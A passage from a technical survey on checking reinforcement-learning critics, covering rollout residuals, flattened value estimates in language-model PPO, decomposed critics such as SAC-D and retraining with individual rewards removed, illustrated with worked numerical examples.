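They also looked for flattening outside language, in FrozenLake, a grid maze where the agent tries to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so each cell's value is again a probability of success. As the maze grew, the critic's predictions became less accurate and varied less sharply from cell to cell. However, the training setup stayed the same for every size, so the critic had more cells to learn with no more training, and undertraining may explain part of the trend.

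#### Training on fewer states

If dense training flattens the critic, training it on fewer states should help. Li and colleagues propose applying the critic's loss at only three points in each response, at 30%, 60% and 90% of its length, with a fourth at 95% in long responses. To measure the effect, they subtracted each response's average from both the predictions and the reference values. This removes any error that is constant throughout a response and leaves the error in how the values rise and fall. The remaining squared error was lower than PPO's by 36% at the 30% mark, 11% at the 60% mark and 21% at the 90% mark.

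Those are the same points where the new critic trained, so the figures don't show how accurate it is between them. Each critic was also checked against reference values from its own policy, and the two policies had diverged by then. The policies' accuracy on mathematics problems offers some independent support. Averaged over seven problem sets, it rose from 37.6% with PPO to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 48.5% to 50.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

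The placement of the points mattered. With three randomly placed points, the smaller model reached only 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random points also reduce the number of predictions that the variance penalty covers, so they should have helped if that penalty were the main problem. The result fits better with the argument about near-identical neighbours, or simply with a need to train the critic on late parts of the response.

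During ordinary PPO training, the critic got better at separating responses that ended correctly from those that didn't, but a shrinking share of the variation in its predictions came from changes within a response. A researcher who tracked only the first measure would have concluded that the critic was improving.

### Showing the critic other attempts

A critic for mathematics has to judge whether a half-finished argument is sound, which can be as hard as solving the problem. In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) made this easier by giving the critic other attempts at the same problem. The policy generated eight responses to each problem, and a program marked them right or wrong. When assessing one response, the critic had access to two of the others and their marks (one right and one wrong where possible), but the policy did not.

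The researchers compared this critic with PPO's on training problems, using 256 continuations per state as the reference. The figures below are approximate, and the first three rows are for the last position measured in each response.

| Test | PPO's critic | Critic that saw other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Ranks a successful response above a failed one | 78% | 94% |
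| Picks the best of several attempts, adjusted for chance | 15% | 50% |
| Correlation with step-to-step changes in the reference | near 0 | 0.2 |

A mean squared error of 0.15 corresponds to a typical error of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The critic that saw other attempts had a typical error of 0.22. Those attempts came from independent runs, so they can't have changed the true chance of success from a given state and can only have helped the network estimate it. Much of PPO's error therefore came from its critic failing to work out that chance from the text.

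Near the end of a response, though, the improved critic could have compared the answer with the one in the correct attempt, without following the reasoning at all. That would fit with its lead in ranking, which grew towards the end. But comparing answers can't explain all of the method's benefits, because when Liang and colleagues gave the critic only the correct final answer, the 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 45.6% on five sets of competition problems, compared with 50.3% for the full method.

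Both critics do worst on the last row of the table, which measures whether the critic's output rises and falls with the reference from one reasoning step to the next. The correlations are for the two kinds of step that make up about 90% of the total. Noise in the reference lowers these correlations. The difference between two averages of 256 runs has a standard error of up to 0.044, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely change the chance of success. Even so, a critic that ranks finished attempts correctly 94% of the time may give little information about which step made an attempt succeed or fail.

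Liang and colleagues also report explained variance, but their figures aren't comparable with the 0.7 to 0.9 in VinePPO. PPO's critics scored 0.45 for the smaller model and 0.56 for the larger one, measured against the actual outcome of each response and not against an average of many continuations. A single outcome is partly luck. The paper includes a proof that separates the two, which for a reward of 0 or 1 comes to

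average of (R − V̂)² = average of V(1 − V) + average of (V̂ − V)².

The first term on the right is luck, which no critic that sees only the state can remove, and the second is the critic's error. In the example of the easy and the hard problem, luck is 0.14 and the flat critic's error is 0.02. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25, so the flat critic scores 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36, while a perfect critic would score only 0.44. Measured against true values, the flat critic would score 0.82 and the perfect critic 1, so a researcher reading an explained variance needs to know whether the critic was compared with outcomes or with true values.

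### What a residual can mean

A residual shows that the critic and the tally disagree, but not why. Besides chance, the disagreement can have several common causes, some of which leave recognisable patterns.

**The critic lags behind the policy.** In most algorithms the policy and the critic learn at the same time. *SARC* (Verma, Chopra and colleagues, 2023) notes that the critic's estimate at any given moment hasn't converged for the current policy. If the latest updates raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 and the critic still outputs 0.5, the residual is −0.1. To test for this, a researcher can freeze the policy, keep training the critic and see whether the residual shrinks.

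**Bootstrapping has spread an error.** A critic can match its bootstrapped target and still be far from the true value, as in the example where it output 50 and the true value was 100. Training a second critic on full returns from the same frozen policy would show how much of the residual comes from bootstrapping. Bootstrapping can't explain the errors in the three language-model studies, because their critics all trained on full returns.

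**The algorithm can bias estimates up or down.** Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 9 or 11 with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates is 11 three times out of four, so it averages 10.5. A policy trained to choose actions the critic scores highly therefore tends to choose overestimated ones, and bootstrapping passes the overestimates on to earlier states. Verma and colleagues describe this bias in the DDPG algorithm. A later algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, which biases the estimates downward. With the same errors, the lower estimate averages 9.5. Residuals with the same sign in most states hint at this kind of bias.

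**The critic hasn't learned a general rule.** The walker's critic was accurate on its training data and inaccurate elsewhere. In VinePPO, the error of PPO's critic grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the opening steps resemble text from training, which the critic can memorise, while later steps are more varied. Averages of fresh continuations instead became more accurate towards the end, where the outcome was more settled. In *Privy to the Foil*, the error of PPO's critic also generally grew with position. The most direct check is to compare the critic's residuals on training states with those on new states.

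**The tally and the critic's target can differ.** The bookkeeping errors described earlier are possible even in careful studies. In the walker study, the PPO agents trained on clipped and normalised rewards and the TRPO agents didn't, so the two need different tallies. Kubo and colleagues define value to include an entropy bonus for every action after the first. Li and colleagues allowed each continuation up to 8,192 tokens, the training limit for an entire response, so a continuation that started late in a long response could run past the training cut-off. They also excluded the least likely tokens when sampling continuations. If training didn't do the same, the reference values are for a slightly different policy. A mistake in units usually produces a constant ratio between the critic's output and the tally, whereas a difference in length limits affects only some states.

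Several causes can be present at once and cancel out. If improvement in the policy makes a critic's estimate 0.1 too low, and an error in evaluating the text makes it 0.1 too high, the residual is zero.

### One reward has no shares to compare

All three language-model studies gave a reward only for a correct final answer, so the collected share of that reward is the state's whole value. Ablation retraining would add no information, because every state would have a value of 0 without the reward, and the ablation difference would therefore equal the collected share.

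The tally can still show that the critic's value is too high or too low. If the critic outputs 0.8 for a partial solution that the model finishes correctly in 10% of runs, the residual is 0.7. But the tally can't show what kind of success the critic is predicting, because a sound proof and a lucky guess both add a reward of 1 to the same total. To separate them, the researcher would have to grade the continuations by some other standard.

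The walker's reward, by contrast, is a sum of terms for moving forward, staying upright and using little force. A researcher could have logged each term in the same rollouts, but Ilyas and colleagues were asking whether the critic predicts the total correctly, and they compared only the totals.

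## Counting reward source by source: Sony's decomposed critic

The critics in the last section each output one total. A critic can also learn a separate prediction for every reward source. MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI added such a critic to soft actor-critic and called the result SAC-D. In Lunar Lander, it has one output for each of nine reward sources, including landing rewards and crash penalties, and each output predicts the future reward from its source. One training run produces all nine component critics, whereas ablation retraining needs new agents for every source.

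### Why the outputs add up

The researcher converts an ordinary critic into a decomposed one by giving the network one output per reward source and training each output only on that source's reward. The algorithm adds the outputs when it improves the policy, because the policy still has to maximise the total reward.

True component values add up because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If the reward at each step is w₁R₁ + … + w_mR_m, where the weights w set how much each source counts, then

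Q^π(s, a) = w₁Q₁^π(s, a) + … + w_mQ_m^π(s, a).

Here Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards, and Q_i^π counts only the reward from source i. Every component must use the same policy and discount, but the sources don't have to be independent and the policy doesn't have to be good.

The learned outputs preserve this property during training. The target for output i is r_i + γQ̂_i(s′, a′), where a′ is the same next action for every output. When all weights are 1, the targets add up to r + γQ̂(s′, a′), the target for an ordinary critic.

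In soft actor-critic, that sum is incomplete because the ordinary target also includes the entropy bonus. SAC-D therefore gives the bonus its own output. The bonus can add up to a large amount. An average of 0.46 per step, as in the earlier example, would total about 46 after discounting for an agent that runs forever with γ = 0.99. Without the extra output, the sum would omit this amount and the policy would have no incentive to earn it.

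### Taking the lower of two critics

Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target, to counteract the overestimation described earlier. With several outputs there are two ways to do this. Suppose the critics make these predictions for the same state and action:

| | Landing | Crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 60 | −30 | 30 |
| Critic 2 | 50 | −10 | 40 |
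| Lower figure for each source | 50 | −30 | 20 |

Choosing the lower figure for each source gives a total of 20, which is below both critics' totals. The sum of the separate minimums can never be higher than the lower total, and bootstrapping passes any shortfall on to earlier states. SAC-D compares the totals and then takes every figure from the critic with the lower total, so here it uses 60 and −30. This fits the purpose of the correction, because the policy is trained to choose actions with a high total, so overestimation builds up in the total.

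### Does the split make the agent worse?

MacGlashan and colleagues compared SAC-D with ordinary soft actor-critic on eight simulated control tasks. Each task's reward was already a sum, so the researchers only had to expose the separate terms. They trained each algorithm ten times per task, ran each final policy for ten episodes and averaged the middle half of the scores. All versions used settings that other researchers had published for the ordinary algorithm.

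The naive version, which took the minimum separately for each reward source, did clearly worse than soft actor-critic. The best version took the minimum based on the total and also used CAGrad, a method for training one network on several objectives whose gradients conflict. Overall, it scored slightly higher than soft actor-critic, though its results varied more. It also trained much more slowly. On a walking task with obstacles, SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26 training steps per second, compared with 142 for SAC-D alone and 174 for soft actor-critic.

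Without CAGrad, SAC-D did badly on Ant, a four-legged robot. Ant episodes rarely end in failure, so the critic had few failures to learn from and made very large errors on them. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that an ordinary critic may be less affected because its errors partly cancel. Suppose SAC-D's outputs predict 5 for forward progress and −3 for control costs just before the robot fails, when both true values are 0. An ordinary critic with the same errors would predict their sum, 2, for a squared error of 4, while SAC-D's separate squared errors would be 25 and 9. When the researchers changed the task so that it never ended early, SAC-D and soft actor-critic performed about equally well.

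### A source's value and its effect on the choice

A component value shows how much reward the critic predicts from a source, but not whether that source affects what the agent does. To measure the effect, MacGlashan and colleagues define the optimal influence of source i as

‖π*(s) − π*₋ᵢ(s)‖,

the distance between the action that the best policy takes in s and the action that the best policy would take if source i had never paid. This is the ideal version of ablation retraining mentioned earlier, which compares actions and not values.

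The researchers approximate the effect of removing a reward without training a new agent. They leave output i out of the existing critic's sum and measure how far the highest-scoring action moves, which corresponds to a single step of policy improvement.

Dropping one reward's output from the critic can give a different answer from retraining without that reward. Suppose an agent can either walk past a room and collect 5, or enter and choose between reward A, worth 10, and reward B, worth 9. Its policy is to enter and take A, so the critic predicts that entering will yield 10 from A and 0 from B. Without A's output, entering scores 0 and walking past scores 5, so A seems to decide whether the agent enters. But an agent retrained without A would still enter, and take B. Dropping the output misses this because the remaining outputs still predict rewards under the policy that takes A.

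The same problem arises when a researcher changes the weights of a trained agent's components. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) splits action values into weighted components and describes reweighting them as a sensitivity analysis, not an estimate of values under a new policy. *Strategy Masking* (2025), which lets users turn components up or down after training, also distinguishes such changes from training with fewer rewards.

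#### From a new action to a slope

A second approximation replaces the search for the best action with a small step uphill from the current action ā. The influence becomes

I_i(s) = λ‖∇Q̂(s, ā) − ∇Q̂₋ᵢ(s, ā)‖,

where ∇ is the slope with respect to the action, λ is the step size and Q̂₋ᵢ is the sum without output i. Everything except output i cancels, which leaves λ times the steepness of w_iQ̂_i. A source has high influence if a small change in the action would change its predicted reward a lot. Dividing each influence by the sum of all of them gives fractional influence.

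MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate this with three sources and a two-dimensional action. The third source, mentioned earlier, has little influence because the agent receives its large value almost whatever it does. The first source also has little influence, but this is because the second outweighs it. Without the second source, the policy would move towards the first one's peak.

The slope formula can miss that kind of imbalance. Suppose the action is a throttle setting a, the first source is worth 10 − a² and the second is worth 10 − 9(a − 1)². The total is highest at a = 0.9. Removing the first source would move the best setting by 0.1, to 1, while removing the second would move it by 0.9, to 0. But the slopes at a = 0.9 are −1.8 and 1.8, so the formula gives both sources the same influence. This happens at any exact peak with two sources, because the slopes must cancel there, but the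 agent in the illustration is only near its peak.

In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the agent relied on them too much. Exact potential-based shaping, as in the corridor problem, would have had no influence, because it adds the same amount whatever the agent does. Either these rewards depart from that form or the learned slopes were inaccurate, but we can't tell which from the influence figures alone.

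### Wrong predictions for single sources

Giving the critic a separate output for each reward source makes some errors easier to find. A trained lander's predictions generally matched the rewards it later collected, but its landing prediction stayed flat at the end of the episode when it should have been rising.

The cause was that the simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing reward. The observation doesn't change during the wait, so the critic's output can't change either, even though the true value rises as the reward gets closer. With γ = 0.99, the true value goes from 79% of the reward to 100% over the last 25 steps. The researchers added an input that counts the time since the lander stopped moving.

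To measure the improvement, they recorded 2,000 episodes from the trained policy and fitted two new networks to the landing reward, one with the extra input and one without. They tested both on the last 25 steps of 200 further episodes, all successful landings. With the extra input, the typical error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation with the actual returns rose from 0.52 to 0.996. These figures describe the new networks, not the landing output of the agent's own critic, but they support the explanation that the observation lacked a clock. An ordinary critic would probably have had the same error, and rollouts would have revealed it as a residual, but the separate output showed which reward to look at.

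The crash output had a different fault. A crash can only lose points, so its value can't be above zero, but after the agent had learned to land, the prediction drifted to either side of zero. This was worst when the agent trained from a small store of past experience. A positive prediction for a penalty is clearly wrong even without a rollout to check it. If the critic predicted only a total, an extra 4 points for crashes could be hidden by a shortfall of 4 elsewhere. MacGlashan and colleagues capped the training target at zero and penalised positive outputs. The predictions then stayed negative, but the agent learned no better, so the visible error had done no measurable harm to the policy.

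In the obstacle-walking task, the robot tended to stand still early in training. The penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the critic predicted almost no forward reward. The researchers suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration, so they trained new agents with the penalty's weight starting at 0.01 and rising to 1 during training. Over ten trials, these agents made significantly more progress in the early stages. This result is better evidence for the diagnosis than the influence figures, because it comes from changing the reward and retraining.

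#### An agent that seemed afraid of hitting its friends

An earlier error of this kind appeared in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), a study of how people understand such agents. The researchers trained an agent to play a simple strategy game with six reward types and showed its component values as bars. Of the 124 participants, those who saw the bars described the agent's decision-making significantly better than those who didn't.

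The bars for damage to friendly units were strongly negative, even for many actions that attacked enemies. But the trained agent seemed never to attack a friend unless it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues traced the mismatch to the learning algorithm, SARSA, which trains each estimate on the action the agent actually takes next. During training the agent sometimes acted at random and could hit friends. Only eight participants noticed the mismatch, all of whom had seen the bars.

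The researchers call this a kind of bug in the value estimates. But the estimates may have been reasonable for the agent while it explored, and wrong only when it always took its highest-scoring action, as it did when people watched it. Rollouts with exploration on and off could test this. If the friendly-damage residual is large with exploration off and shrinks with exploration on, the critic learned the value of the exploring policy rather than the one people watched.

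### Outputs that predict different policies

The outputs of some earlier component critics don't add up to the agent's total value, even when every output is exact. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used one such design, HRA, in driving and Pac-Man games. The agent acts on the sum of its outputs, but each output's training target assumes the next action will be the best one for that output's own reward source.

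When the agent is one step away from choosing between A, worth 10, and B, worth 9, the output for A predicts the reward for taking A, which is 10, and the output for B predicts the reward for taking B, which is 9. These predictions add up to 19, although the agent can collect at most 10. In SAC-D, both outputs use the action that the policy chooses, so if it chooses A, they predict 10 and 0.

Septon and colleagues argue that reward decomposition represents an agent's decisions more faithfully than a saliency map, because it is part of the model that makes the decisions. That is true of HRA even in this example, since the agent acts on the inflated sum. But HRA's outputs don't predict how much reward the agent will collect from each source, so a researcher can't read them as each source's share of the collected reward.

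### When the reward arrives

A critic can also split its total by time. Temporal reward decomposition, a method from Towers and colleagues, has one output for each of the next N rewards and a final output for everything later. The first output trains on the reward the agent just received. Each of the others trains on what the previous output predicts from the next state, because a reward five steps away now will be four steps away after the next move.

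They retrained existing agents for three Atari games in this way. With N = 25, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. The summed outputs also came close to the original agents' values. In one Breakout scene, a version with N = 40 predicted a reward roughly every 15 steps, which is consistent with the ball having to travel back to the bricks between hits. These outputs show when a reward is expected, but not which source it will come from. If a coin and a landing bonus are expected at the same step, the output combines them into one number.

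In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) split predictions by both reward source and time step. They trained a simulated taxi to pick up and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel, then trained separate predictors for the finished policy. The predictors estimate the probability of events such as a pickup, a drop-off or running out of fuel at each future step. Multiplying each probability by the event's reward gives the expected reward from each source at each step.

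The taxi's world is small enough to calculate the true probabilities exactly, so Ruggeri and colleagues could check each predictor without the noise of rollouts. As with the language-model critics, the predictions were very good on average but could be far off in particular states. For running out of fuel, the typical error on actions the policy chose was about 0.002, but the largest error, averaged over ten runs, was 0.17. The penalty for running out of fuel is 100 points, so an error of 0.17 makes the expected reward wrong by 17 points, almost as much as the 20 points for delivering the passenger.

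### What the labels change

To split a value by source, someone has to divide the reward before training the predictors. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model for part of this work, having it rewrite a controller's reward code to return each term separately. An ordinary critic is trained only on the total reward, without this breakdown.

An experiment on simulated trading shows that adding the labels can change the agent. Chistiakov and Yanovich (2026), in *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning*, gave two agents the same four-output critic, starting weights and total reward. The reward combined investment returns with penalties for losses from a peak, trading volume and risk. One critic trained each output on its own reward term, with the loss ½(δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃² + δ₄²), where δ_j is the error of output j against its bootstrapped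 target. The other trained only on the total, with the loss ½(δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄)².

If the errors are 3, −3, 0 and 0, the total is correct, so the second loss is zero and no outputs change. The first loss is 9, and both faulty outputs change. The second critic's outputs also have no fixed meaning, because adding 100 to one and subtracting 100 from another would change neither its loss nor the agent's behavior. Towers and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to train their temporal outputs on the sum alone, and the outputs didn't settle on the correct split.

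Over 30 paired seeds, the agent with labelled outputs did worse in test markets where the level of risk changed. Its largest fall from a peak was about 1.5% of the account larger, and its average return, adjusted for variability, was also lower. Where the market didn't change, the result was inconclusive. The critics had only 468 parameters each, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger networks. Labels can also help, as they may have done on the obstacle-walking task, where SAC-D with CAGrad clearly beat soft actor-critic. In either case, adding labels changes the critic and may change how its agent behaves.

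A component critic therefore can't show how an existing single-output critic computed its value. Suppose a single-output critic gives a state a value of 12, but the policy collects 7 from coins and 3 from landing. A researcher could freeze the policy and train component critics that predict exactly 7 and 3. These critics would describe the policy correctly, but they wouldn't explain the original critic's extra 2 points. The original network may not contain separate estimates for coins and landing.

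Rollouts can check a component critic much more closely than an ordinary one. The researcher fixes the first action, runs the policy many times and subtracts the average return collected from each source from the matching output. This gives a residual for every source, and with all weights at 1 the residuals add up to the residual of the total. If the landing output is 8 too high and the crash output 8 too low, the errors cancel in the total but appear in the separate residuals. The check needs no extra runs, because every rollout already contains the rewards from all the sources.

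MacGlashan and colleagues more roughly compared the outputs with the rewards the agent collected later in the same episode. Luck affects the rewards in a single episode, and choosing only successful landings makes the returns higher than the average from the same states. These problems matter little once the lander is resting on the pad. When it is high above the ground and might still crash, the comparison would need many runs from the same state.

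## Retraining with one reward removed: tool-using language models

Unlike component critics, retraining can show what an agent would be like without one of its rewards. Groups that train language models to use tools often retrain them with one reward term removed, to check that every term in a complicated reward is useful. They compare how well the retrained models perform and don't look at learned values, but their results show how ablation retraining can go wrong.

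### Five rewards for calling tools

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained language models on tasks that require several calls to software tools, often in a fixed order. They built 20 simulated services, such as a bank, a calendar and a shop, with 343 tools in total. Each task had a reference list of correct calls, and the reward was a weighted sum of five terms.

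| Term | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.5 | Average score of the model's calls: a third of a point each for naming an available tool, giving the required arguments in the right format, and running without an error |
| Coverage | 0.5 | Share of the reference steps that the model completed in the right order |
| Efficiency | 0.15 | Penalty for making more calls than a budget allows |
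| Tool name | 0.2 | Share of the model's calls that use a tool from the reference list |
| Argument values | 0.1 | Share of argument values that match the reference, among calls that already match a reference step |

The efficiency penalty is there because coverage alone encourages extra calls, each of which is another chance to match a reference step. The budget is 1.5 times the reference number of calls. A task with four reference calls has a budget of six, so a model that makes nine calls is three over and gets −0.5 × 3/6 = −0.25, or about −0.04 after weighting.

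The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It generates a group of responses to the same prompt, 16 in this study, and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. This average replaces the critic's estimate used in PPO, so GRPO has no critic.

Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B five times, for 350 steps each, setting a different reward term to zero each time. A sixth variant kept all five terms but cut the budget to the reference number of calls. They tested the models on BFCL Multi-Turn, which covers tool calls over several turns of conversation; τ²-bench, which simulates customer service; and T-Eval, which tests separate skills such as planning and choosing a tool. The changes in brackets are from the paper and sometimes differ by 0.1 from those calculated from the rounded scores.

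| Variant | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No validity | 23.8 (−5.2) | 30.7 (+2.1) | 74.8 (−3.4) |
| No coverage | 26.6 (−2.4) | 29.0 (+0.4) | 76.7 (−1.5) |
| No efficiency | 25.0 (−4.0) | 28.5 (−0.1) | 76.5 (−1.6) |
| No tool name | 23.0 (−6.0) | 27.8 (−0.8) | 75.8 (−2.4) |
| No argument values | 30.6 (+1.6) | 24.5 (−4.2) | 77.6 (−0.6) |
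| Flat budget | 22.4 (−6.6) | 25.5 (−3.1) | 78.6 (+0.4) |

Without the tool-name reward, the model lost 6.0 of the 10.2 points that training had added on BFCL Multi-Turn. Removing the argument reward, which has the smallest weight, left the model slightly worse on τ²-bench than before training but better on BFCL Multi-Turn. Abdelaziz and colleagues suggest that the model went back to making calls aggressively once wrong argument values no longer lowered its reward. On the first two benchmarks, the model did worse with the flat budget than with no efficiency penalty.

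These differences may be partly or wholly noise. The paper gives no number of seeds and no error bars, so each row may be a single run. In another experiment, the researchers regenerated the training data with a different language model and trained Qwen3-4B again with the full reward. Its BFCL Multi-Turn score fell by 6.4 points, from 29.0 to 22.6, and they describe the results as within noise. If they are right, every fall on that benchmark from removing a single term is also within noise. Otherwise, the method depends on which model writes the training data.

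Abdelaziz and colleagues also did a rough version of rollout accounting, plotting the average of each reward term at the start, middle and end of training with the full reward. In three of the four models they trained, including Qwen3-4B, the efficiency penalty shrank towards zero as the model learned to make fewer unnecessary calls. Its share of the collected reward was therefore small by the end, although removing it lowered the BFCL Multi-Turn score by 4.0. If that fall is real, this penalty is like the crash penalty for a lander that no longer crashes. The paper doesn't include the same breakdown for the retrained models, which would have shown how much of the remaining reward each one collected.

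### A collapse and three unfinished runs

Luv Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching for information. Its main reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The other terms were a reward for grounding the answer in the search results and penalties for the cost of searching, redundant searches and faulty actions. Verma combined them as

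reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) × (the other terms),

where σ is a function that rises from 0.5 at F1 = 0 to 0.73 at F1 = 1. An answer with an F1 of 0 therefore earns nothing for good grounding.

When F1 was the only reward left, training collapsed. The model searched far more than necessary without getting more answers right, and Verma stopped the run near step 600. None of the runs that were meant to remove one term at a time was completed. The run without grounding ran out of memory near step 618, Verma paused the one without search costs near step 250, and the one without the redundancy penalty had not begun. Verma labels all three as incomplete but counts the run without grounding as moderate evidence that grounding is essential. That seems too generous, because a run can run out of memory for reasons unrelated to the missing reward.

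Verma attributes the collapse to the use of a single reward, which gives the model only one direction to improve in, whereas several different rewards are unlikely to stop being informative at the same time. This fits how GRPO works. Suppose four responses are all correct, with search costs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Under F1 alone, each earns 1, so none is above average and the model learns nothing. With the search cost included, they earn 0.93, 0.85, 0.78 and 0.71, and the model learns to search less.

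However, the explanation can only apply to questions that the model sometimes gets at least partly right. If all four responses have an F1 of 0, the full reward is also 0 for each, so the extra terms can't help. The chapter on the collapse contains no measurements of the updates, so Verma's account remains a hypothesis.

### When the retrained agent fails to learn

A collapse like this is the main confound in ablation retraining. An agent may need a reward to explore or to keep training stable. Without that reward, the agent fails to learn, and its low value is weak evidence of what the original critic valued. Some rewards exist mainly to support exploration or stability. *3SPO* (2026), for example, adds a reward for novelty to keep language-model agents out of repetitive loops. Removing it lowered performance by about 7% on two benchmarks.

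*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar collapse in search agents trained with PPO. With F1 as the only reward, the agents increasingly gave no answer, while their accuracy on the questions they did answer stayed fairly stable. A wrong answer and a missing answer both earned 0, so the agents lost nothing by not answering questions they couldn't get right. The collapse went away when the researchers added penalties of 0.1 for not searching and 0.1 for not answering.

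Suppose an agent trained with both penalties has a value of 0.5 for some question. It always searches and answers, so it never incurs a penalty, and the penalties' collected share is 0. An agent retrained without them stops answering, and its value is 0. The ablation difference for the penalties is therefore 0.5. This whole difference comes from the retrained agent's failure to learn, and the re-optimisation gain U is −0.5. The difference doesn't measure how much of the original critic's value the penalties account for, since a penalty can't add to the reward that an agent collects.

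Verma's model and those of Xu and colleagues all collapsed when F1 was the only reward left, but Verma's searched too much and the others stopped answering. The studies used different algorithms and models, among other things, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Still, what an agent does without a reward can depend on how it was trained as well as on which reward is missing.

#### The same best policy, with different results

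The confound is easiest to see when removing a reward can't change which policy is best. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained PPO agents to cross a small grid with a strip of lava across it. The strip had one opening, and the agents could see only a 7 × 7 patch of cells. Some agents received potential-based shaping rewards that followed the shortest safe path to the goal. This kind of shaping doesn't change which policy is best, apart from a small effect of the time limit. The conditions differed only in the reward, and each used ten seeds.

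All ten agents with shaping learned the task, reaching the goal in 93% of final tests on average. Without shaping, one of the ten never learned, and the average was 76%. In five unshaped agents examined more closely, 88% of timed-out episodes ended before the agent had crossed the lava. The agents weren't finding the opening, which is a failure of exploration.

Shaping could also hurt learning. In a version with a wall instead of lava and a 5 × 5 view, all ten agents without shaping learned, but three of the ten with shaping never did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one possible cause by shifting the potential, but two of ten agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

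The paper contains no critic outputs, but its formulas show how failed runs would affect a comparison of values. The potential at the start is −1, so shaping adds 1 to the value. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps has a value of about 0.78 without shaping and 1.78 with it. If the retrained agent also takes 20 steps, the ablation difference is 1, the same as the collected share. If it never learns, its value is 0 and the difference is 1.78. With nine successes and one failure, the average difference is 1.08, which matches neither outcome, so a researcher should look at each seed separately.

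The result can also depend on when training stops. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), five agents trained without a shaping term learned to balance a pole much more slowly, on average, than agents trained with one. *PyVision-RL* (2026) describes a vision model that did slightly better early in training without its reward for using tools, but worse by the end.

If U_k is negative, the original policy collects more of the remaining reward than the retrained one does, so no further training is needed to detect the learning failure.

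### Why a score can't stand in for a value

Neither of the first two studies measured an ablation difference, because both used GRPO, which has no critic to compare. The training plot in *Synthesize and Reward* shows the average training reward, although it is labeled "critic/score/mean".

Removing a reward from training doesn't change the benchmark test. It can change the value even if the agent behaves as before, because the value is a sum of the rewards in training. Suppose a model trained by Abdelaziz and colleagues makes no excess calls and gets 0.9 for validity, 0.6 for coverage, 0.8 for tool names and 0.5 for argument values. After weighting, its reward is 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.16 + 0.05 = 0.96. If a model retrained without the tool-name reward gives the same responses, its benchmark scores stay the same, but the value falls by 0.16. If the retrained model also learns less well and collects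 only 0.63, the value falls by 0.33, and the benchmark scores probably fall too.

Test scores and a critic's values can move in opposite directions. An earlier version of Verma's reward added all the terms together, so the model could earn points for grounding without a correct answer. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50, while the average share of exactly correct answers on test questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. An accurate critic would have predicted more reward as the model got worse at its task.

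### The closest existing comparison

No study seems to have published the values that critics trained with and without a reward assign to the same states, whether in games, robotics or gridworlds. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) came closest in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained agents to merge a simulated car into a lane that already had another car in it. They gave the reward for forward progress a weight of 0 for one agent and weights from 1 to 4 for the others, and kept the weights on the other rewards the same.

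Gajcin and colleagues wanted to know when two agents act differently because they have different preferences rather than because one is less able. They collected states where the agents chose different actions and rescaled each agent's values to between 0 and 1. They kept a disagreement only if both agents were confident in their choice, gave the state similar values, and gave similar values to the states they had reached ten steps later.

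They also compared pairs of agents trained on the same reward, and fully trained agents with agents trained for a tenth as long. None of the disagreements in these pairs passed the filter. When they compared the agent with a progress weight of 4 to the one with a weight of 0, 927 of 2,756 disagreements passed. With a weight of 1 instead of 4, none of the 1,490 disagreements passed, and the agent merged behind the other car, as the agent with a weight of 0 did.

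In one same-reward pair, both agents were trained with a progress weight of 1, yet they disagreed 2,910 times, almost twice as often as one of them disagreed with the agent trained without the progress reward. A raw count of disagreements is therefore weak evidence of a reward's effect.

The study used the values only to filter states, and the paper doesn't report them. The filter discards states whose rescaled values differ by 0.1 or more, which could include the states where removing the reward mattered most. Rescaling hides other differences. If one agent's values run from 0 to 20 and the other's from 0 to 10, a state that the first values at 10 and the second at 5 becomes 0.5 for both, so the ablation difference of 5 disappears.

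### What a comparison of values would need

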